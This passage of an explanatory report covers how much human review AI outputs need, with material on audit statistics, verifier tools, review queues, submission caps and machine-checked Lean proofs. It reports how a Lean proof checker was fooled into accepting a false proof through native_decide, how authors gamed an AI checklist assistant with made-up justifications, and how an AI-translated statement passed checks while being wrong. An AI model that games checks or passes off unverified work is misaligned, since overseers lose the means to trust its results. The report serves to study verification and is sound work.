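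With a 5 percent error limit, the algorithm spared experts from providing between 14 and 60 percent of the labels on five sets of texts and images. Fixed cut-offs were much less reliable. Accepting every label for which GPT-4o stated less than 10 percent uncertainty led to an error rate of 3 percent for the political bias of articles, but 10 percent for headlines' stance on global warming. Stated uncertainty below 10 percent therefore can't serve as a universal standard for skipping review.

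### Discarding bad outputs unread

When good outputs are rare, as in attempts at hard mathematical problems, most of the reduction in human review comes from discarding bad outputs before a person reads them. A one-sided checker is meant to reject as many bad outputs as possible while keeping its false-rejection rate below a set limit. The limit is important because nobody normally reviews what the checker discards.

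Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the human work that remains. If a share *g* of candidates is good, and the checker has detection rate *d* and false-rejection rate *f*, people review this many candidates for each good one they receive:

1 + (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*) / (*g*(1 − *f*)).

The checker OSVERIFY separates finding possible errors from judging them. A language model splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for errors in the whole and in each part. OSVERIFY then assesses each suspected error 16 times and estimates how likely it is to invalidate the solution. It rejects the solution if that estimate is high enough for any one error. The idea is that judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof.

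Nie and colleagues compared OSVERIFY with asking a model 16 times whether the whole solution was correct and counting the votes. On one set of competition problems, with false rejections held to 5 percent, voting caught 38.4 percent of wrong solutions and OSVERIFY caught 70.4 percent. With extra training for the second step, OSVERIFY caught 89.6 percent. At these rates, if one candidate in 20 were good, an expert would have to read about 13 candidates for each good one after voting, seven after OSVERIFY and three after the trained version, compared with 20 without any checker. Averaged over the benchmarks, OSVERIFY left 46 percent fewer wrong solutions for people to review than voting did, and the trained version left 57 percent fewer.

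Each cut-off in these comparisons was set and tested on the same solutions, so false rejections could exceed 5 percent on a new batch. A team using such a checker should confirm the cut-off on a second sample and have people read some of the discarded outputs.

Discarding an output may also be the wrong response to a real error. Nie and colleagues ran OSVERIFY on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after correction. A gate that discarded every paper with a confirmed mistake would have lost all 11, so it makes sense to send repairable work back for revision.

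### Errors that no flag covers

A checker can also flag suspected errors for people to examine. The danger is that a team treats the absence of a flag as permission to skip review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this problem for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if wrong payments reach 6 percent of the total. Some states check cases before paying, but they don't have enough staff to check every case.

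Caseworkers make these decisions, and the simulated AI compares their entries with the documents on file. It can detect a wage copied incorrectly from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no trace of it. A statistical risk score can identify households in which errors are common, including errors of omission, but a reviewer then has to search the case without knowing what to look for.

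Chohlas-Wood considered the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 percent. Reviewing only the AI's flags brought 19 of them below the threshold, and reviewing cases by risk score alone brought down 25. Combining the two, by checking the flags first and then searching the riskiest unflagged cases, brought down 26. In jurisdictions where both risk-score review and the combined approach could get below the threshold, risk-score review typically cost about seven times as much. Massachusetts needed the second step, because reviewing the flags alone left it above the threshold and the ordinary review of unflagged cases brought it below.

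Nobody has yet shown that an AI can produce such flags reliably. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80 percent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 percent of its flags are real. It also assumes that checking a flag takes half as long as an ordinary search of one part of a case and is more likely to correct the error. When the simulation varied which errors are visible, flags alone succeeded in anywhere from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions, while the combined approach always succeeded in at least 25. The combined approach therefore depends much less on knowing the checker's blind spots in advance.

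It also misses some errors, though, because nobody searches a flagged case for anything beyond its flags. A household with a mistyped wage may also have an undisclosed job, and a reviewer who corrects only the flagged wage will miss the job. This is one reason Washington, D.C., stayed above the threshold.

### The price of dropping review

A team may want to stop reviewing a whole class of outputs because it believes that the error rate is below the break-even rate. Lijo works out how much checking it takes to justify that belief. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *k* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*k*. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the team needs enough clean audits to make that chance 5 percent or less:

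*k* ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − *p*) is close to *p* when *p* is small. For the break-even rate of 0.85 percent in Lijo's example, the team needs 352 audits without an error.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Time at 15 minutes per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours |
| 0.85% | 352 | 88 hours |
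| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 hours |

A stricter standard therefore requires more human work before it saves any. If ordinary review takes four minutes per output, a reviewer can check 1,320 outputs in 88 hours. A team that produces only a few hundred a year would do better to keep reviewing them.

The test is also hard to pass. A model whose true error rate is half the 0.85 percent limit has only a 22 percent chance of producing 352 correct outputs in a row. To have an 80 percent chance, it needs an error rate of about 0.06 percent. A team can allow for one error by auditing about 560 outputs instead, but it has to decide this beforehand. If it keeps adding audits until the result looks good enough, the 95 percent confidence no longer holds.

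The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 80 percent of errors, the team needs about 440 clean audits instead of 352. The audited outputs also have to be a random sample of the ones that would skip review. If only the highest-confidence summaries will skip review, clean audits of summaries in general don't show that those are safe enough.

### When the count starts again

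The 352 audits are evidence about one model doing one kind of work. A new model may make different mistakes, and a model that has summarised 352 employment contracts correctly may still misread patents. When the model or the subject changes, the team should restart the count at zero and review every output until the new count is complete.

Under READY's rules, an organisation that changes only its reliability target or its estimate of review costs can recalculate the cut-off from existing records. If it changes the definition of a correct answer, it can rescore the saved outputs, provided the records contain everything the new definition requires. After a material change to the model, its tools or the kinds of cases it handles, the organisation has to run the system again and repeat the test.

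Error rates can also rise when nobody has knowingly changed anything, for example because users start asking harder questions, so people should keep auditing a random sample of the outputs that skip review. The chance of noticing a problem depends mainly on how many outputs they audit, rather than what share. If the error rate jumps to 5 percent, a monthly sample of 20 outputs has a 64 percent chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance.

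A single error doesn't prove that quality has fallen. With 60 audits a month and an error rate of 0.85 percent, the team will find an error about every two months. It could agree to restore full review if it finds three or more in a month. If the error rate stayed at 0.85 percent, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 1.5 percent of months. If the rate jumped to 5 percent, the team would have a 58 percent chance of noticing within a month. With a lower threshold, it would find problems sooner but restore full review needlessly more often.

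The food-benefit programme already runs audits of this kind. Every month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors recheck each file, interview the household and collect new information. This can reveal an undisclosed job that they would probably miss if they only reread the same documents. An audit that uses only the evidence available to the automated checker is likely to miss the same errors.

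### Fewer readers in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested selective review on real patients and evaluated it by their later outcomes. In standard screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. About 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

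A cancer missed at screening is an escaped error, and it may be discovered only when the woman develops symptoms. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among nearly 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading.

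The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's preset standard for accepting the new method was to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. This is good evidence that less reading did not make screening much worse, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

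At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial didn't remove human review. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas, which may explain the higher sensitivity, rather than the way it allocated readers. AJMC, a US healthcare publication, notes that the trial covered one country and one screening round, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. A trial in England that began in November 2026 should provide evidence from a different health service. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

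By the time outcomes like these are known, the software may have changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent, and to about 45 percent of interval cancers, as before. If a clinic installed the newer version and kept the rule of two readers for a score of 10, the rule would select a different group of women, and MASAI's results would no longer apply directly.

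## Keeping total review work within capacity

A team's review load, the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one takes to review, has to fit within its review capacity. Better drafts take less time to review, but people may well ask for more of them, which can cancel the savings. In Lijo's example, drafts with a 10 percent error rate are worth 12.3 minutes of checking each, so 1,000 drafts a month take about 206 hours. If a new model cuts the error rate to 2 percent, each draft needs only 4.3 minutes, and the same 1,000 drafts take about 72 hours. If demand then rises to 3,000 drafts a month, review takes about 215 hours, slightly more than with the old model. Because 8.5 errors still get through in every thousand drafts, tripling the number of drafts also triples the escaped errors, from about 8 to 25 a month.

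If the team has only 150 hours, it can give each of the 3,000 drafts three minutes, and about 33 errors a month get through. Something similar seems to happen at patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### When the work grows every year

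Naito also calculates how long a team with spare capacity has before it runs out. If capacity is *s* times the current load and stays the same while the load grows by a fraction *g* each year, the load exceeds capacity after

ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*) years.

For example, suppose a team could handle three times its current load, which is growing by 30 percent a year.

| What the team changes | Years until the load exceeds capacity |
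|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 |
| Doubles capacity | 6.8 |
| Slows growth to 15 percent | 7.9 |
| Cuts the load by 95 percent, once | 15.6 |
| Slows growth to 5 percent | 22.5 |
| Stops growth | Never |

At 30 percent annual growth, doubling capacity adds 2.6 years however much spare capacity the team has. The time gained by slowing growth increases with spare capacity. A team whose capacity is 1.2 times its load will reach its limit in about eight months. Halving its growth rate would extend that to 16 months, and doubling its capacity would extend it to more than three years. Halving growth adds more time than doubling capacity only if the team acts early, while its capacity is still more than about 2.2 times its load.

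Naito describes the underlying constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The result assumes that growth continues at a compound rate and that reviewers' capacity does not grow the same way. It applies to institutions where anyone can submit, a person is accountable for errors, and no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct. Naito has evidence that submissions are increasing at these institutions, but none on whether each one takes longer to review.

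Many approval gates fall outside these conditions because the same organisation runs both the generator and the review. Naito's example is a hospital whose staff use AI for diagnosis, where the amount of work depends on the number of patients. A team that generates its own drafts can limit its review work even more simply, by stopping generation when the review queue reaches a set length.

### Why queues form before capacity runs out

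Even a team with enough hours in total can keep people waiting, because outputs arrive unevenly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for a single queue. The average wait before a review starts is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × the average time per task.

ρ (rho) is utilisation, the share of capacity in use, and *c*² measures how much task durations vary, which is zero if every task takes equally long. The first factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), is 4 at 80 percent utilisation and 19 at 95 percent. If every review takes exactly 12 minutes, the average wait is 24 minutes at 80 percent and nearly two hours at 95 percent. Trying to eliminate reviewers' idle time will therefore create long delays.

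Because of the second factor, AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing the draft, but 15 percent of drafts have an error that the reviewer misses and that later requires rework averaging more than two hours. Tasks average 51 minutes with AI, but their times vary much more. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the mean wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If nine arrive every ten hours, the manual team is close to overload, and AI cuts the mean wait from about five hours to three.

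When a team has more work than it can do by hand, AI can bring the total within capacity only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time needed to do the task by hand, and if the team uses AI for enough tasks. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week and receives 45 one-hour tasks. If using AI saves nine minutes per task, the team needs to use it for at least 34 of them. If 48 tasks arrive, even using AI for all of them isn't enough. The team will overestimate the time saved if it leaves out the time customers or other departments spend correcting errors that reviewers missed.

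Overload also changes how carefully reviewers should check drafts. In Lijo's formula, a minute of review counts as one minute. Bartolucci and Vivo add the delay to everything else in the queue. If this delay tripled the weight of a minute in Lijo's example, the break-even error rate would rise from 0.85 to 2.5 percent. The best checking time for drafts with a 10 percent error rate would fall from 12.3 to 6.8 minutes, and drafts with a 2 percent error rate would get no check.

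This is especially worrying when busy periods also bring riskier work. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, risky drafts become more common and the extra checking lengthens the queue. At first, reviewers skip drafts that they think have less than an 11 percent chance of containing an error, but once the queue has grown, they skip anything below 33 percent. They skip more because of the queue, not carelessness, so a reminder to be thorough would probably do little unless somebody also shortened the queue or accepted the delay.

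An organisation can protect review quality by fixing the hours reviewers spend and letting unfinished work wait. Naito points out that this limits the reviewers' workload but not the backlog. If 120 hours of review work arrive each week and reviewers complete 100, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week. After a year, a new submission waits more than ten weeks.

### Submission surges since 2019

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, publishes its submissions and reviews. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports that reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, or about 43 percent a year. Reviews rose faster, from 4,764 to 75,859, and each paper has received about four since 2021. Review capacity, at least as measured by the number of reviews, can therefore grow at a compound rate for years, whereas Naito's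 result assumes that it doesn't.

Most authors can also review papers. From 2025, ICLR required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, so more submissions bring more reviewers. The rule didn't cover area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Gan and Gan report that submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 in 2024 to 14.1 in 2025. These figures are ratios of published totals, not counts of what each chair handled, but they suggest that recruiting reviewers moved part of the bottleneck to area chairs.

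The quality of the reviews is harder to judge. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, but remained above the 2019 level. Reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, mostly before 2024. Both changes are small, and Gan doesn't attribute them to the growth in submissions. More seriously, Naito cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. If that is right, the number of reviews considerably overstates how much checking humans did.

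arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without prior peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth was thus about 10 percent a year until 2024 and about 40 percent a year afterwards. The latest month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

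On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI. 闻乐 (2026) explains that a rejected paper still counts towards the limit because moderators have already spent time on it.

Patent offices may face the same problem, but there is less evidence for it. Naito cites a report by Nikkei xTECH, a Japanese technology publication, that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. These figures don't show whether the increase lasted beyond December.

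Organisations see a similar shift in their internal documents. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report from an industry panel they held in New Zealand that reviewing and polishing used to take about 20 percent of the effort that went into an advanced draft, and now takes more than 80 percent. The share can rise this much even if each document takes no longer to review. If drafting falls from eight hours to half an hour and review still takes two hours, review's share rises from 20 to 80 percent. The strain comes when writers use the time they save to produce more documents. Tate and Yang report that some reviewers then let documents through because they can't keep up.

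### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Hours available | Must keep growing with the load |
| Stronger automated checkers | Outputs that reach people, or minutes per output | Some questions still need a person |
| Submission caps | Number of outputs | People submit through colleagues or put more into each submission |
| Fees | Number or size of outputs | Wealthy submitters can pay |
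| Shared validation | Number of times people check the same thing | One missed error reaches every user |
| Evidence from submitters | Minutes per output | Moves work elsewhere, and evidence can be fake |

Hiring reviewers suits a team that is close to its limit, as the growth figures show. Recruiting submitters as reviewers is more durable because capacity then rises with volume, but it works only where submitters can competently judge each other's work. For example, a company can't ask the people who request legal summaries to check them.

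An automated checker helps most when it takes over a question completely. Gan gives an example in which machines can do 20 percent of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60 percent gets checked. If the number of outputs doubles, the share checked falls to 40 percent. If machines could do all the checking, the share would stay at 100 percent however many outputs there were.

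A checker that only imitates reviewers may not help at all. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) argue in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* that predicting the score a human reviewer would give produces more scores but no more scrutiny. They want AI tools to produce evidence that reviewers can inspect, such as whether a paper's code matches its description. In their model, when reviewers can check only some claims, authors gain more from making weak work look convincing. Past a certain point, an author who cares only about acceptance puts no effort into being right, even though the conference's scores may still look reliable.

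Caps limit the number of submissions directly, but people can get around them. arXiv's cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Naito expects authors under a cap to put more into each submission, which could raise review time per item. arXiv might partly welcome fuller submissions, since it has complained about "salami papers" that spread one piece of research over several submissions.

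Fees have similar side effects. The European Patent Office charges for each claim in an application after the fifteenth. Naito cites research showing that when the office introduced such fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept their protection just as broad. A fee also deters only people who expect to gain less than they pay. Naito considers making applicants spend time instead of money. They could file at any time and keep that filing date, but they would have to wait in person before an unusually large or extra submission could join the review queue. That would stop someone from flooding reviewers with 100,000 easily produced drafts, because each would need its own wait. But if a filing is worth $10,000 to someone whose time costs $30 an hour, only a wait of more than 333 hours would deter them. Naito doesn't recommend the scheme as it stands.

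Sharing a validation can save more review work than any of these when many people need the same item. Suppose 100 people would otherwise each spend 12.3 minutes checking it. If one reviewer checks it for everyone, an escaped error does 100 times as much damage, so a longer check is worthwhile. With the figures in Lijo's example, the best checking time rises to about 35 minutes, which is only 21 seconds per user. But the reviewer has to know that the item will be widely used, or they will check it as if it were for one person.

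A gate can also require submitters to provide evidence that is quick to check, such as a test that fails before a code change and passes after it. Written assurances are much weaker evidence. You et al. describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, another machine-learning conference, in which authors could game an AI checklist assistant with made-up justifications. Even a sound requirement may only move the review work elsewhere. In 2025, arXiv began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review before posting, according to The Decoder. This reduces the work for arXiv's moderators but relies on journals and conferences, some of which are also short of reviewers.

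### Are caps fair?

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap ties the amount of science entering the record to moderators' time, when it should depend on how much science is being done. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now go from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. The cap treats a careful researcher's third paper of the month the same as a mass-produced one. It also restricts someone working alone more than a group with 20 possible submitters.

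Naito replies that an overloaded institution rations review anyway. Without a stated limit, it does so through delays and cursory reading, or by favouring applicants with good reputations or well-known affiliations. Those methods are also unfair, and they are harder to challenge because nobody announces them. Undetected errors then harm people who never submitted anything, such as patients. Naito argues that a right to submit doesn't include a right to immediate processing, just as a hospital treats everyone but sees urgent cases first.

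This reply is persuasive for a per-person limit at an institution that really is overloaded, but weaker for limits that require applicants to spend time or money. Naito accepts that waiting in person would be harder for people with disabilities, people in remote places and people with low incomes, and that exemptions would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Naito also thinks a cap would be much harder to justify in court cases, where access is a right rather than a service.

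A higher limit for authors with a good record would address part of Avasthi's complaint. But somebody would have to assess the records, which would take up the time the cap is meant to save, and newcomers would be at a disadvantage. Deferring papers over the limit to a later month, without judging their content, would be cruder but take less work.

### Is human checking becoming the scarce resource?

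Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from single institutions to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling exponentially, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking the work can fall. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and human verification, rather than intelligence, becomes the main limit on economic growth. Meanwhile, companies have a reason to release unchecked work because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

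As evidence, Catalini and colleagues point out that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits the theory but doesn't test it, because those were also things early models could do. The paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't measure how the cost of checking has changed.

In some cases, machines have reduced review work by cutting the number of items people must judge or the questions they must answer about each one, though people still make a judgement. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent without any clear increase in missed cancers. The mathematical checker OSVERIFY left people with far fewer wrong solutions to review than a simpler AI check did. A proof checker can remove the need for anyone to read a proof line by line.

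However, these are one-off improvements, and volume can outgrow them. If the amount of work grows by 30 percent a year, it returns to its original level 2.2 years after a 44 percent reduction. To offset that growth indefinitely, better checkers would have to reduce the human time per output by about 23 percent every year. Comparing two tools at one moment doesn't show whether any field has managed this.

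Catalini and colleagues also doubt that AI can safely take over the checking. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* presents the argument that two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors and create false confidence. That is a good reason to test AI checkers on planted errors, but not to rule them out. In Litvak's test, the errors missed by different models overlapped only partly.

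Human checking can also be scarce because an institution hasn't automated what it could. Gan classifies about 52 percent of ICLR submissions as based on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a system's performance. ICLR could in principle check many of those results by rerunning the code, but it doesn't. It asks people to review these papers in the same way as papers based on mathematical proofs, which make up about 12 percent of submissions. Rerunning the code wouldn't show whether a result was important, but it would leave reviewers more time to judge that.

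## Approving machine-checked proofs

A proof checker can spare people from reading a proof, but a person still has to approve the theorem's formal statement. That statement may be only one line long, but even experts sometimes approve one that doesn't mean what they think it means.

### How Lean checks a proof

The proof checker Lean dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem it addresses as a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. A very small theorem shows the main parts:

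`theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩`

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement that *n* + *n* is even for any natural number *n*, and the rest is the proof. `Even` is defined in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The proof uses *n* as that number, and Lean confirms that the two sides match. If somebody had defined `Even` so that every number qualified, Lean would still accept a proof of this statement, but the theorem would give no information about *n* + *n*.

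For longer proofs, people and AI models use tactics, which are programs that fill in steps. Tactics can have bugs, so Lean passes their results to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed logical rules. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with a second kernel that other people wrote.

Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The three standard ones are, roughly, that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that a proof may pick an element from any collection that has one, and that a proof may treat related objects as equal. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether an author has left a gap in the proof with the placeholder `sorry`.

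Another program, comparator, checks whether a submission proves the intended theorem or a slightly different one. Someone trustworthy must first write the intended statement in a separate file, as participants point out in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025).

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and a reviewer found a critical gap two months into an intensive check. Wiles published a corrected 129-page proof in 1995, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete proof that Lean could check.

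Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics during the run and only one line of Lean, the goal statement, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

| Part of the work | Size | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal statement | One line | People wrote it, and comparator matched it to Mathlib's version |
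| Proof | About 13 million lines, including 29,511 theorems | Lean's kernel and two external checkers, comparator and nanoda |
| Axioms | Three, all standard | Lean's own list, and the external checkers |
| Code that is neither a definition nor a proof | About 100 lines | Kevin Buzzard read it |

Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, he compiled Anthropic's code and ran comparator on it himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged roughly 100 lines, which defined a convenience tactic.

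Such lines are worth inspecting because they can interfere with the checking. Participants in Rute's discussion recall a 2023 demonstration in which code of this kind produced a proof of a false statement, and `#print axioms` did not reveal the problem. They also mention a setting that turns off the kernel. Buzzard's inspection relied on the agent to find all the unusual lines. If the agent missed one, an external checker would probably still have rejected a bad proof, because it checks the exported result without running the tactics that produced it.

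Reading all 13 million lines at one line a second would take about 3,600 hours. The human share was so small partly because Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to state. Its formal statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so almost anyone can confirm that it matches what Fermat meant. Most modern theorems depend on layers of specialised definitions. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) examined 207 recent papers from that journal, one of the most prestigious in mathematics. Only 40 had a main result that could be stated using definitions already in Mathlib. For another 30, writing the definitions would be a major research project.

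Approving the final theorem also doesn't approve the intermediate results used to prove it. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare some of these results with the papers they came from. One important step shows that certain curves are "modular". The main source defines this through a geometric relationship, while the Lean code requires a match between two sequences of numbers. Asher's audit found no theorem in the code that connected the two definitions. This doesn't affect the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but anyone who reused the intermediate result with the source's definition in mind would be relying on a link that Lean hadn't checked.

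Buzzard was already 99.9 percent sure that Wiles's theorem was right, so the formal proof added little to his confidence. The speed of the formalisation matters more for review, because Buzzard expects authors will soon be able to formalise new research as they produce it. That would make refereeing much less painful and expose results that papers assume because they are "known to the experts".

### When the formal statement is wrong

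In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described a mistake in a project on prime numbers. An AI coding tool had translated an inequality into Lean, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, quickly proved it. The inequality contained the term *n*^(3/2), but Lean had treated 3/2 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 1. For *n* = 100, Lean used 100 instead of 1,000.

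Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, says he was probably at fault for not reviewing the translation carefully enough, because it compiled and "looked" right. He adds that a person writing the proof might have noticed it was suspiciously easy, whereas an AI tool may not. Somebody would eventually have found the mistake when trying to use the inequality in a later step. A mistake in a project's final theorem would not be caught this way, because no later step uses it.

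A mistake in a formal statement is more dangerous if the statement is still true. If the mistake makes the statement false, the attempt to prove it should fail, and somebody will probably investigate. A true statement that is weaker than its author intended can pass every automated check. In the extreme case, the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem applies to nothing and a prover can prove it in a few lines.

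Browning and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often experts miss such mistakes. Over ten months, they wrote formal statements for the main results of 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, leaving the proofs to others. Mathematicians experienced in Lean then reviewed each statement in depth for missing assumptions, wrong edge cases and misreadings. Where a paper was unclear, they asked its authors what they meant.

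The team then had AI models audit every statement, first Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. The audits found no mathematically significant problems in 32 statements and mistakes in the formalisation of 11. For the other seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. One paper, for example, didn't say that a certain quantity had to be at least 2. If that quantity equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and the theorem implies that a positive number is no greater than zero.

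Experts had therefore written and approved 11 wrong statements out of 50, or 22 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 13 to 35 percent. The rate could be higher for harder material, since 47 of the 50 statements came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels. Browning and colleagues don't say how many mistakes the human reviewers caught before the audit, so the share of mistakes that reviewers catch can't be calculated. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections of this kind.

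People wrote and approved the statements, but AI models found mistakes they had missed. People then reviewed the models' findings and fixed the statements before release. Nobody has reported another mistake since, and by October 2 AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements. This is some reassurance that those 40 are not false, but one could still be too weak.

The audit worked partly because the models were instructed to try definitions on special cases and to look for a simple proof or disproof of the whole statement. Lean can confirm a disproof, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the model that found it. But if a model reports only that the statement differs from the paper, a person has to read both and decide whether they differ.

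Better organisation can reduce how much reviewers have to read. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library with formal versions of 20 papers in economics and computation, and partial versions of four more, in nearly a million lines of Lean. Each paper has a short file containing only its definitions and theorem statements. A language model judges whether every statement in the paper has an accurate Lean counterpart, and a person can confirm each translation on a dashboard.

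Garg considers translation the step where errors are most common. But the compact file may not be enough to catch them, because nobody systematically validates the definitions in the library's shared code. If a paper's statement uses one of those definitions, a careful reviewer should read it too.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's usual check marks. It exploited a disagreement between two versions of a function that extracts part of a text. Lean uses a logical definition of the function for reasoning and compiled code to run it quickly. Given a request for one byte at an enormously distant position, the logical definition returned an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text.

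Both answers could enter a proof through `native_decide`, a feature that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as true. Lean could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel applied its rules correctly to an extra assumption, that the compiled code was right. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows that `#print axioms` exposes this assumption by listing a fourth axiom, created by `native_decide`, beside the three standard ones. Anthropic's proof depends only on the standard three. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and resolved the rest within five days.

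A reviewer doesn't have to reject every proof that uses compiled code. In 2025, the company Harmonic used `native_decide` in proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and an expert who reviewed each use concluded that the uses were fine. But a proof checker is supposed to make that kind of review unnecessary.

Listing axioms does not protect against a bug in the kernel itself, which could let a false proof pass using only the three standard axioms. A developer building an alternative kernel found such a bug in May 2025, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another of Buzzard's posts, links to a postmortem of another in August 2026. Checking the proof with a second kernel is the best available defence, although the two kernels could share a mistake.

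So far, people seem to have more trouble describing proofs accurately than checking them. *The Footprint Moved*, from the site Artificial Wasteland, reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Under the newest release of Lean, two of the files failed to compile and the list of axioms changed for eight theorems, though nobody had edited the files. An approval should therefore record the version of Lean as well as the theorem.

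### What people still had to judge in OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts from October 2026 over a sign error. None of the three had a Lean version. A complete Lean version would have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

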